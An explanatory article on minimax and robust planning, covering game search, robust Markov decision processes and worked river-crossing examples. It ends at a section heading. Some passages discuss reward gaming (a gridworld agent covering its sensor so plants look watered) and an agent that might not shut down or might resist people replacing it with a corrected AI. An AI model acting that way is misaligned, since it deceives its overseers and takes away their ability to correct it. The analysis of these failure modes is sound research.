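# Planning against a worst-case environment: how minimax planning makes agents safer and what it costs

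## World models, game search and the worst case

In minimax planning, an agent treats its environment as an opponent. For each plan, it assumes the worst outcome consistent with what it knows, then picks the plan whose worst outcome is best. The method comes from game theory and statistics. It matters for artificial agents because many of them plan with models learned from data, and a learned model can have serious errors that its designers have not found.

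Minimax planning is attractive for safety because the plan should do at least as well on average as its worst-case value, provided that the real environment is among those the agent considered. The drawback is that it makes the agent cautious, and the agent can become so cautious that it does nothing.

### Minimax search on a small tree

The procedure is easiest to see in a game with a real opponent. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, illustrated it with a small tree. White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each, so nine positions can arise. An evaluation function gives each position a number that is high if the position favours White. Shannon's rough version mostly counted material, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn, and made small adjustments for mobility and weak pawns.

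Black wants the number to be low. After White's first move, the lowest of the three numbers that Black can reach is +1. After the second it is −7, and after the third it is −6. White therefore plays the first move. A deeper search works back from the last positions to the present one, taking the minimum wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White does. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 variations for a whole game. A practical program therefore has to stop at some depth and use the evaluation function to score the positions it has reached.

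The +1 is a guaranteed minimum, not a forecast. White might gain much more if Black plays carelessly, and the second or third move might do better against a weak player, but minimax search ignores these possibilities. The guarantee holds only if the evaluations are right and the list of Black's replies is complete. In chess, the rules determine that list. If a programmer left out one legal reply, White could end up well below +1.

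### From a rival player to Nature

Most decisions don't involve an opponent, as when a robot on a riverbank is uncertain about the current. The agent can still use the same calculation by replacing Black's replies with the ways the environment might turn out. It finds the worst case for each option, then chooses the option whose worst case is best. Writers on the subject often call the imagined opponent Nature.

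The mathematics began with John von Neumann. *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* recounts that he proved the minimax theorem in 1928 for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players have finitely many strategies and may randomise, the most that one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold that player, so neither gains by finding out the other's strategy. The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea to decisions under uncertainty in papers from 1939 onwards and then in a book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), where he also showed that the theorem can fail when there are infinitely many strategies. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, neither can guarantee anything better than a loss.

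One of Wald's examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods after testing only a sample. In this game, the inspector picks a decision procedure and Nature picks the true share of defective items. The outcome is the inspector's risk, which is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the cost of testing. A minimax solution is a procedure with the lowest possible maximum risk. Wald recommended it when no probability distribution over the true state exists, or when the experimenter does not know the distribution. He conceded that Nature hardly wishes anyone harm, and thought it only "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. People still disagree about whether that attitude is rational.

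The same principle, stated in rewards instead of losses, is called the maximin rule. An option's worst-case value is the lowest expected reward it could bring, given what the agent does not know. The agent chooses the option with the highest worst-case value. Expected reward is the average reward over chance outcomes, weighted by probability.

### Planning with a world model

A world model is an agent's description of what its actions lead to. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated driving, compares it to the foresight of an experienced driver, who imagines the next few seconds before starting a manoeuvre. A planner can use the model to simulate many sequences of actions, then carry out the most promising one. The model may be a set of equations written by an engineer or, as in *SAFER*, a neural network trained on recorded experience.

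Planning theory usually gives this description the form of a Markov decision process. In the definition that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses, the process has five parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself
- a set of actions
- a reward for each step, which may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows
- transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state
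- a probability distribution over starting states

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. It may randomise, and in the general case it may look back at everything that has happened so far. Running a policy in the process produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The usual score is the expected discounted return,

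R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the average over chance outcomes and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary planning looks for the policy that maximises R(π, P) with P fixed at the best available estimate, the nominal model.

An agent can easily misestimate P badly enough to choose the wrong actions. In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, an agent moves from a starting state to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then returns to the start. The first action reaches the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. An agent that estimates p at 0.6 will always take the first action, which is the worse one if p is actually 0.4.

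Minimax planning replaces the single P with an uncertainty set U, which contains the transition probabilities the agent has not ruled out. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U. Planning over many steps requires a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard formula that relates a state's value to the values of the states after it.

### What a search does to a model's errors

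A modest error in the nominal model can do harm even if its overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel across all plans. The planner carries out only the plan with the highest predicted value, and a plan can rank highest because it is good or because the model overrates it.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the effect for business decisions. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest case, in which three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85, and with ten options it averages 1.54. A planner that searches with a world model may compare thousands of plans, but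 similar plans share many of their errors, and Smith and Winkler expected positively correlated errors to reduce the effect.

The proof is short, and Qu and colleagues give a version of it for planners. Write J(a) for the value that the model predicts for plan a and J*(a) for the true value, so that the model's error is e(a) = J(a) − J*(a). Let â be the plan that the planner picks and a* the plan that is truly best. Since â has the highest prediction, J(â) is at least J(a*). Subtracting J*(â) from both sides gives

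e(â) ≥ e(a*) + [J*(a*) − J*(â)].

The bracket is the regret, the true value lost by missing the best plan, and it cannot be negative. If the model has no bias at any fixed plan, e(a*) averages to zero over the training data the model might have received, so the planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan on average by at least the average regret. The same inequality, rearranged, bounds the regret by the size of the errors at two plans, the chosen one and the best one. A model can therefore predict well on nearly all its training data and still lead the planner to choose a poor plan, if it errs at the plan the search chooses.

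Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this within single searches. Their planner drew 300 action sequences at a time, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones around those, and repeated the cycle 30 times. They ran the current plan in a simulator after every cycle. On a task called Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 cycles, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one case the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator it ended up on the wrong side of the wall. Predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones on Wall about as well as random guessing would.

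The damage varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, the loss was 8% or less. On Wall, the search exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images. Success rose to 82% after retraining on corrected labels, and reached 76% with a consistency check on the planned actions and no retraining. Better data and better checks can remove much of the problem when the fault is known.

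Planners can also overestimate their returns for reasons other than the search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on learned models and found that all of them overestimated their return by nearly the same amount, about 2 units. The paper attributes this to the way the value estimates were trained, which tends to make them too high, and finds no evidence that gradient-based search exploited the model more than random sampling did.

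People who evaluate decisions make the same mistake as planners when they use one model both to choose a policy and to report its benefits. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal. All but two evaluated their policies with a method that has this bias.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing the options. It works if the prior is sound. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities should come from, the difficulty that led Wald to the minimax solution. Worst-case planning needs only the uncertainty set. If the true environment lies in the set, every plan's true value is at least its worst-case value. This holds for all plans at once, so picking the plan with the highest worst-case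 value cannot make that value an overestimate. Plans the agent knows little about also tend to look less attractive, because thin data leave a wide range of possibilities, which usually means a low worst case.

### A robot at a river

A robot has to get a delivery across a river. It can wade through the ford, take the bridge or wait on the bank. Wading is quick and earns a reward of 10, or 0 if the current sweeps the robot away. The robot's best guess for the probability of being swept away is 0.1, but it has seen few crossings and cannot rule out anything between 0.02 and 0.5. The bridge is a detour and earns a reward of 6, or 0 if it collapses. The robot's best guess for the probability of collapse is 0.01, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.05. Waiting earns a reward of 1 for certain.

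A planner that relies on its best guesses values the ford at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the bridge at 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, so it chooses the ford.

A maximin planner lets the opponent choose any probability within the plausible ranges. The opponent chooses 0.5 for the ford, which leaves 5, and 0.05 for the bridge, which leaves 5.7, so the robot takes the bridge. It behaves exactly like a best-guess planner that assigns a 0.5 chance to being swept away and a 0.05 chance to the bridge collapsing. Wald proved more generally that, under weak conditions, a minimax solution is also the best response to some "least favorable" set of prior probabilities.

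The third planner, outcome-level maximin, gives the opponent even more power by letting it choose the outcome itself from all possible outcomes, however improbable. The opponent can make the river sweep the robot away or the bridge collapse, so both crossings are worth 0 and the robot waits.

| Action | Value at the best guess | Worst case over the ranges | Worst possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
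| Ford | **9** | 5 | 0 |
| Bridge | 5.94 | **5.7** | 0 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The second robot's choice depends on the upper end of the ford's probability range. If the data had ruled out probabilities above 0.4, the ford's worst case would have been 6, and the maximin planner would have waded too. If the best guesses are right, taking the bridge lowers the expected reward by 3.06. If they are wrong, it raises it by at most 1. Someone who finds the bridge obviously sensible probably thinks losing the robot is worse than 0, and the rewards should reflect that. The probabilities make no difference to the third robot, which would stay on the bank even if the chance of a collapse were one in a billion.

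All three planners apply the maximin rule. The first lets the opponent choose only one probability for each crossing, the second any probability within a range, and the third, in effect, any probability from 0 to 1. The river, data and rewards are the same in each case, so whether the robot wades, takes the bridge or stays where it is depends on what the opponent may choose.

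## What the imagined opponent may choose, and when it moves

Designers have let the opponent choose probabilities, outcomes and other things, including the agent's goal. They must also decide when the opponent moves and how much of the agent's behaviour it sees first. These choices can change the worst-case value even if the uncertainty set stays the same.

### From single outcomes to whole world models

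The most powerful opponent picks outcomes directly. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, brought this version into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case total cost. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, gives its update rule in terms of rewards. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it sets

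Q(s, a) ← min{Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′)},

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The number can fall but never rise, so the table remembers the worst result so far. If the current sweeps the robot away in one of a thousand trial crossings, the ford's value drops to 0 and stays there. Until that accident, on the other hand, the table shows no danger at all. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

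In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent may pick the transition probabilities, the rewards, or both, but the outcomes are still drawn at random. Grand-Clément explains that the problem is easier to solve when the opponent picks only the rewards, because the expected return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities.

*Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, lets the opponent choose both the dynamics and the reward function, as long as they are compatible with the recorded data and some prior knowledge. Without the prior knowledge, the opponent could put a disaster in every situation that the data missed. The paper assumes that the environment is deterministic and Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the situation can change the result of an action only by a proportionate amount. The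 further a plan strays from recorded situations, the more the opponent can make its result worse.

Control engineers often keep the model fixed and let the opponent add a limited disturbance, such as a gust of wind, at each step. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes robust controllers that compute a bounded set of all the states these disturbances could produce. The engineer has to supply the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds it.

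### Who moves first

The effect of timing is clearest in the game of matching pennies. The agent and the opponent each put down a coin, and the agent gets 1 if the coins show the same face and 0 if they don't. The opponent always knows the agent's policy, including any probabilities in it, but may or may not see the agent's coin before it moves.

| Agent's policy | Worst-case value if the coin is hidden | Worst-case value if the opponent sees the coin |
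|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Heads with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Randomising helps only in the middle column, where the opponent must respond to the policy as a whole without seeing how the coin landed. If the coin is fair, neither choice gives the opponent an advantage. Once the opponent can see the result, it picks the other face. If it had to move first, in full view of the agent, the agent would always get 1.

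A river's flow does not depend on the robot's coin toss, so the middle column usually suits a natural environment. However, the 0.5 is an average over the agent's tosses, and on any single occasion the agent may still get nothing. Grand-Clément adds that randomising can be hard to justify in practice, for example in health care, where a doctor would have to choose a patient's treatment at random.

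When the game lasts many steps, it also matters whether the opponent chooses only once or again at each step. In Grand-Clément's small process, described earlier, the agent keeps returning to a starting state where one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If the opponent can set p to either 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that knew p would earn a discounted return of 4.74.

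If the opponent sets p only once, the agent can toss a coin to choose its action on the first visit, see where that action leads, and pick the right action from then on. This guarantees 4.29. If the opponent may reset p at every visit, the agent learns nothing from past visits, so its best option is to keep tossing the coin, which guarantees 2.37. If the opponent also sees each action before it sets p, the agent never reaches the good state and earns 0.

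Grand-Clément distinguishes three kinds of opponent that make a new choice at each step. One moves after seeing the agent's current state and action, another after seeing only the state, and the last before seeing either. Giving the opponent more information can lower the agent's worst-case value but never raise it, because the opponent can ignore what it knows. Seeing the state gives the opponent no advantage if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that its choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Against an opponent that sees every action, the two take turns as in chess, and the agent has an optimal policy that never randomises.

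When the opponent should choose depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the current has a fixed strength that the robot doesn't know, the opponent should choose once, and the robot can learn from its crossings. If the current changes from day to day in ways that earlier crossings don't reveal, the opponent should choose again each time. A designer who is unsure can assume the opponent chooses each time, since it could still make the same choice every time, so the floor holds in both cases. In Grand-Clément's process, this precaution lowers the floor from 4.29 to 2.37.

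### Planning a fixed sequence or planning to react

The timing of the agent's moves also matters. Suppose the robot has decided to wade and must stay on the ford, which extends 2 metres to either side of a centre line. The crossing takes five steps, and during each one the current can push the robot up to 1 metre upstream or downstream, while the robot can move itself up to 1 metre in either direction.

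A planner that fixes all five sideways movements in advance cannot find a safe plan. Whatever movements it chooses, the opponent can push five times in the same direction, so the robot's possible positions at the last step span 10 metres, while the ford is only 4 metres wide. A planner that looks for a rule can instead have the robot move back at each step by however far the last push displaced it. The pushes then never add up, and the robot stays within 1 metre of the centre line.

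Engineers call the fixed sequence an open-loop plan and the rule a feedback plan. With u for the robot's movements and w for the pushes, the open-loop planner solves

max over u₁, …, u₅ of min over w₁, …, w₅,

and the feedback planner solves

max over u₁, min over w₁, max over u₂, min over w₂, and so on.

Shannon used the alternating form for chess, where White sees Black's reply before choosing a second move. Its worst-case value is never lower than the open-loop value, because a feedback planner can always choose a rule that ignores its observations.

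Open-loop caution is often unrealistic, because many agents that plan a fixed sequence of actions do not carry out the whole sequence. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes model predictive control, in which the controller plans a sequence over a limited horizon, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. The robot will therefore correct its course as it goes, but the calculation leaves those corrections out, so it may reject a ford that the robot could have crossed.

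Planning the reactions takes more computation, since the plan must include a response to every sequence of pushes. If the model is linear and the cost function is convex (bowl-shaped), the planner only has to consider the most extreme pushes. Even then, with two extremes per step, there are 32 sequences over five steps and about a million over twenty. A common compromise, tube-based control, fixes the correction rule in advance and optimises only the path that the rule keeps the robot close to.

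The caution of a fixed sequence is justified when an agent cannot react in time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test environments for AI safety problems. In one, the agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge that shifts by one cell between training and testing. It can sense the lava and steer round it, or follow a path that keeps as far as possible from the lava it met in training. Leike and colleagues consider both approaches important, because keeping far from the lava protects the agent from changes between sensor readings.

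### An opponent that picks the goal

The opponent tries to lower the agent's score, which is not the same as harming the people the agent works for. If the score leaves out something those people care about, worst-case planning does not protect it and can even make matters worse.

In another of the gridworlds, an agent waters tomato plants, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. Its reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and when the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, all the plants look watered but continue to dry out. An ordinary reward maximiser would head for the bucket. If an imagined opponent can raise the drying rate, watering brings less reward but the bucket still gives the full reward, so a worst-case planner has even more reason to use it.

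One proposal for making AI systems safer lets the opponent pick the goal itself. The designers don't know which utility function, or scoring of outcomes, is right, but they can list a set V of candidates. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π],

where X is the outcome and O stands for what the agent knows about the world it is in.

The candidates need a common zero point. Adding 100 to every score in a utility function doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but it can change which candidate has the lowest score. The proposal therefore shifts each function so that its expected value is 0 if the agent shuts down immediately. Since the agent can always get 0 by shutting down, the policy it chooses must score at least 0 under every candidate. If the right function is in the set, the agent should leave things no worse, on average, than if it had never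 acted.

If the set contains both a function v and its opposite −v, whatever raises one lowers the other, so this guarantee may leave the agent no option but to shut down. The guarantee is also relative to O. A plan that looks harmless to the agent may look harmful to people who know more, and nobody can write down everything people know. The zero point is also hard to calculate, because it depends on what people would do without the agent.

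The agent can learn about the goal even if no one specifies how probable each candidate goal is. Suppose there are two candidates and three outcomes. Outcome A scores 5 under the first candidate and 0 under the second, outcome B scores the reverse, and outcome C scores 3 under both. With no evidence, the maximin choice is C, with a worst-case value of 3. (Tossing a coin between A and B would guarantee an expected score of only 2.5.) Now suppose the agent sees a signal that points to the right candidate with probability 0.75, whichever one that is. If it chooses A or B according to the signal, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either candidate. This is more than 3, so the maximin choice is now to use the signal.

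This kind of learning works only if the agent observes something that depends on the goal. Grand-Clément gives a similar case, in which the opponent chooses once which of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cannot see its rewards can guarantee a return of 5 by tossing a coin each time, while one that sees them can guarantee 9.5. In the proposal, this requirement conflicts with the safety guarantee, which needs O to contain as much of what people know as possible. But if O describes the world in enough detail, it may determine what the agent will see next regardless of which candidate is right, and later observations then carry no information about the goal. The proposal offers no way to resolve this conflict while keeping the guarantee intact.

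A variant also gives the agent a task u. The agent maximises ε times its expected score on the task plus the minimum over V, where ε is a small number that limits how far any candidate's score can fall. If the agent treats the press of a shutdown button as evidence that u is the wrong task, it would ideally become more cautious. But it might not shut down, because if it has already lowered some candidate's score while working on u, its best next step may be to keep acting to raise that score again.

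Critics raised two objections to the basic proposal. The first is that the agent may resist later corrections. Suppose one candidate goal is a mistake, and people will eventually notice and build a new AI without it. The agent then has a reason to stop them, because the new AI will neglect that goal. But the zero point already includes what people would have done without the agent, such as building the new AI. Stopping them would push the score of the new AI's goal below zero, which the agent avoids if that goal is in V. If it isn't, nothing protects it, and a goal that people work out only later is especially likely to be missing from V.

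The other objection is that a candidate with very low scores would take up all the agent's effort, since only the minimum counts. The common zero point removes the simplest version of this problem, but a candidate whose score is much harder to raise than the others will still take up most of the agent's resources. Suggested remedies include a soft minimum, which gives the other candidates some weight, and a rule that starts close to an ordinary sum and approaches maximin only as the agent's resources grow.

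### Real friends and real foes

Some environments do respond to the agent's plans, and not always to its disadvantage. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, proposed a way to describe the difference between friendly and hostile environments. Their example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. In each round, the machine secretly places a reward behind one arm, and the agent gets the reward if it pulls that arm.

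The machine has a default strategy Q, which puts the reward behind the first arm with probability 0.4 and behind the second with probability 0.6. It can depart from this default in response to the agent's strategy, as if it had spied on the agent, but departures carry a cost. The resulting probability of placement z is

P(z) ∝ Q(z) exp(β U(z)),

where U(z) is the agent's expected reward if the machine chooses z. At β = 0 the machine is indifferent and sticks to its default. A positive β makes it friendly and a negative β makes it hostile, and the further β is from zero, the more strongly it reacts.

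Ortega and Legg compared two ways of playing 1,000 rounds. One tossed a fair coin every time, and the other pulled each arm exactly 500 times by a fixed rule. The formula gives these average rewards per round:

| Machine | β | Coin tosses | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

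The coin protects the agent from the hostile machines but also keeps the friendly one from helping. As β falls towards minus infinity, the machine becomes the matching pennies opponent that knows the policy but cannot see the coin.

In another experiment, Ortega and Legg gave the agent four arms with different average payoffs. The higher an arm's average, the less its payoffs varied. Against a roughly indifferent machine, the agent's best strategy was mostly to pull the arm with the highest average. Against hostile machines, it had to spread its pulls over several arms. With friendly machines, it did best to settle on a single arm. The friendlier the machine, the lower that arm's average and the more variable its payoffs, because a friendly machine can more easily shift variable payoffs upwards. An agent that misjudges how friendly or hostile its environment is will therefore play the wrong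 strategy, even when the environment is friendly.

An agent can test whether it faces a real opponent by varying its strategy and checking whether the environment's responses change in ways that the agent's actions alone don't explain. If the responses show no such change, the opponent is only part of the planner's calculations.

Leike and colleagues turned the idea into a test with three rooms. Each room contains two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the green room, a friend predicts the agent's next choice from its past ones and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe predicts in the same way but puts the reward in the box the agent is least likely to open. In the white room, chance decides which box holds the reward. The agent should pick one box and stick to it in the green room, learn which box holds the reward more often in the white room, and randomise in the red room.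 Leike and colleagues trained the agent separately in each room, but required a single algorithm to do well in all three.

In 2017 the researchers tested two then-recent deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. They trained each for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms struggled to reach the maximum return on the robustness problems, which include the three rooms. Neither had a built-in way to tell a friend from a foe. Rainbow's training schedule also cut its random actions from 100% to 1%, which left it little of the randomness needed in the red room.

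A maximin agent that expected an opponent everywhere would toss a coin to choose a box in all three rooms and find the reward half the time. No agent can guarantee more against an opponent that knows its policy. In the green room, an agent that always opens the same box would soon find the reward nearly every time.

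## Computing a worst-case plan step by step

If the uncertainty set has a suitable structure, a planner can find the plan with the best worst case by working backwards one step at a time, as in Shannon's chess tree. It usually can't test every policy against every model, because even three actions and 20 states give about 3.5 billion policies that pick one fixed action per state, and most uncertainty sets contain infinitely many models.

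### The robust Bellman equation

Grand-Clément traces robust Markov decision processes, in which an uncertainty set U replaces the single transition model P, to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The standard version comes from two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In that version, the opponent picks a separate distribution over next states for each state s and action a, from a set U(s, a). The worst-case values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

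v(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

v(s) is the highest expected return the agent can guarantee from state s onwards, p(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The square bracket contains the reward for the step plus the value of the next state, discounted by γ. The opponent picks p to make the average as low as possible, and the agent picks the action whose lowest average is highest. If every U(s, a) contains only one distribution, the opponent has no choice and the formula becomes the ordinary Bellman equation.

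### Two crossings of a river

Suppose the robot at the river now has two crossings to make. Completing a crossing earns a reward of 10 by the ford or 6 by the bridge. Waiting earns a reward of 1 but uses up a crossing, and losing the robot ends the trip. As before, the chance of losing the robot is between 0.02 and 0.5 at the ford and between 0 and 0.05 on the bridge. The trip has a fixed end, so γ can be 1.

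The planner starts with the last crossing, where it faces the same choice as in the one-crossing example and can guarantee 5.7 by taking the bridge. It then uses 5.7 as the value of getting safely through the first crossing.

| Action | Worst case, last crossing | Worst case, first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × (10 + 5.7) = 7.85 |
| Bridge | 0.95 × 6 = **5.7** | 0.95 × (6 + 5.7) ≈ **11.1** |
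| Wait | 1 | 1 + 5.7 = 6.7 |

The robust plan is therefore to take the bridge twice, which is worth about 11.1 in the worst case and 0.99 × (6 + 5.94), or about 11.8, if the best guesses are right. A best-guess planner takes the ford twice, which is worth 0.9 × (10 + 9) = 17.1 if the best guesses are right but only 0.5 × (10 + 5) = 7.5 in the worst case. The robust plan is thus worth about 5.3 less than the ford plan if the best guesses are right, and about 3.6 more in the worst case.

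The right amount of caution also depends on how much of the trip is left. If the data had ruled out probabilities above 0.4 for the ford, the robot would wade on the last crossing, where the ford would guarantee 6. It would still take the bridge on the first crossing, because losing the robot there would mean losing both deliveries. The bridge would guarantee 0.95 × (6 + 6) = 11.4, and the ford would guarantee 0.6 × (10 + 6) = 9.6.

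### Finding the worst probabilities

Each crossing has only two outcomes, so the opponent makes the bad one as likely as it can. When an action has many outcomes, each with its own range of probabilities, the planner can find the worst distribution in two stages. It first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the state that is worst for the agent and filling each state to its upper limit before moving to the next worst.

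Suppose crossing the ford has three possible outcomes. The robot arrives dry, which is worth 10, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. It arrives with a wet parcel, which is worth 6, with a probability between 0.05 and 0.4. The current sweeps it away, which is worth 0, with a probability between 0.02 and 0.3. The lower limits add up to 0.47, which leaves 0.53 to assign. The opponent uses 0.28 of this to raise the chance of losing the robot to its upper limit of 0.3, and the other 0.25 to raise the chance of a wet parcel to 0.3. The chance of a dry arrival stays at 0.4, so the worst-case value is 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8.

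No permitted distribution gives a lower average, because any further change would have to move probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The planner only needs to sort the next states by value, so including the opponent adds little computation to ordinary planning. Fast methods also exist for sets of all distributions within some distance of the best guess, under several measures of distance.

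### Repeating the calculation until the values settle

Many tasks have no last step to start from. For these, the planner can use robust value iteration. It begins with any values, such as 0 for every state, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation and uses the results as its new values. It repeats this until the values barely change.

To see why it works, suppose two sets of values differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and distribution, the right-hand sides differ by at most γd, because averaging can't widen a gap and the discount factor shrinks it. Taking the minimum over distributions and the maximum over actions can't widen it either. Each round therefore shrinks the largest gap to at most γ times its previous size. The correct values stay the same from round to round, so any starting values approach them. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less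 than 1% of its original size.

If the robot repeats the river trip forever and γ is 0.9, its worst-case value starts at 0 and rises to 5.7, 10.6 and 14.7 in the first three rounds. It reaches 31.1 after ten rounds and 39.0 after thirty, and converges to 39.3. The robust plan always takes the bridge. The best-guess plan does too, because losing the robot now means losing all future deliveries, which makes even a 10% risk too high.

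The planner can stop without computing the correct values exactly. Grand-Clément shows that if a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), every value is within ε of the correct one. The policy that is best according to those values then has a floor within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the highest possible. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this gap is at most 0.18.

### Rectangular sets and randomised policies

The equation lets the opponent make the choice that is worst for the agent in every state. This gives the right answer only if the opponent can make all those choices together, which rectangularity ensures. The opponent then has the same freedom as the agent, whose action in one state never restricts its action in another. Finding the worst case for a given policy becomes an ordinary planning problem, in which the opponent acts by choosing among the permitted probabilities.

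Rectangular sets come in two kinds. If a set is rectangular by state and action, the opponent chooses separately for every action in every state. If it is rectangular by state, the opponent still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may depend on each other, as they could if a single unknown wind speed affected both the ford and the bridge.

An agent never needs to randomise if the set is rectangular by state and action. The opponent can make each action as bad as possible regardless of how often the agent uses it, so a mixture of actions guarantees no more than the best action in it. If the set is only rectangular by state, randomising can help. In the earlier process, where the two actions lead to the good state with probabilities p and 1 − p, a coin toss guarantees 2.37 because any change in p that hurts one action helps the other. If the opponent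 could choose the two probabilities separately, it would make both actions lead to the bad state, and the guarantee would fall to 0.

The agent rarely has to mix many actions. If only one number is unknown in a state, mixing two is enough. But the exact probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a planner can only approximate. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with only two states, the best policy takes an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

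For sets that are rectangular by state, the agent can ignore the past only if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If p has to be either 0 or 1 and the opponent chooses once, the agent can learn the value of p from the first visit, which raised the floor to 4.29 in the earlier example. If p can be anything between 0 and 1, the opponent can choose 0.5. Every policy then earns 2.37 on average, so learning does not help.

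### The same problem as a two-player game

Robust planning is closely related to stochastic games, which Shapley introduced in 1953. In these games, two players' actions jointly determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. Satia and Lave noted the resemblance in 1973, and Grand-Clément sets out the exact correspondence.

If the set is rectangular by state and action, the players take turns. The agent picks action a in state s, moving the game to an intermediate position (s, a). The opponent then picks a distribution from U(s, a), and the next state is drawn from it. Each step of the original problem becomes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ. If the set is convex and rectangular by state, the two players choose at the same time, as in matching pennies, so the agent may need to randomise.

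Players in a stochastic game see each other's past choices and can react to them, while the opponent in a standard robust process chooses its probabilities once. With discounted rewards, this doesn't matter in the cases above, because both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position. It can matter if the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, because good play in some of those games depends on the whole history.

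The game also has an equilibrium, in which the policy and the model are best responses to each other. A robust policy is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for one particular pessimistic model, as in the one-crossing example.

### The price of rectangularity

Rectangularity makes the calculation easy by letting the opponent combine choices that may be impossible together. Suppose a robot makes a trip with two legs. It wades the first, where the reward is higher in shallow water, and takes a raft on the second, where the reward is higher in deep water. The river level x is fixed but unknown, between 0 and 1. The reward is 10(1 − x) for the first leg and 10x for the second, so the total is always 10.

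A rectangular opponent chooses the level separately for each leg. It sets x to 1 while the robot wades and to 0 when the robot needs the raft, so the worst-case total reward is 0. If the robot could instead wait and earn 1 on each leg, the planner would choose that guaranteed 2, even though the trip would in fact always earn 10.

The floor of 0 is valid, since the true total can't fall below it, but it is far too low. It would be exactly right if the river could change between the legs in ways the robot couldn't predict. More generally, Grand-Clément shows that letting the opponent choose again at each step, after seeing the state, is equivalent to enlarging the uncertainty set to the smallest rectangular-by-state set that contains it. A rectangular set therefore suits an environment that keeps changing, but it can badly underestimate a plan's value when the environment is fixed and unknown.

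In this example the planner could avoid the mistake with little computation. The river level affects only the rewards, so standard linear programming can find the worst case while using the same x for both legs. This shortcut isn't available when the uncertainty affects transition probabilities.

### Why the general problem is hard

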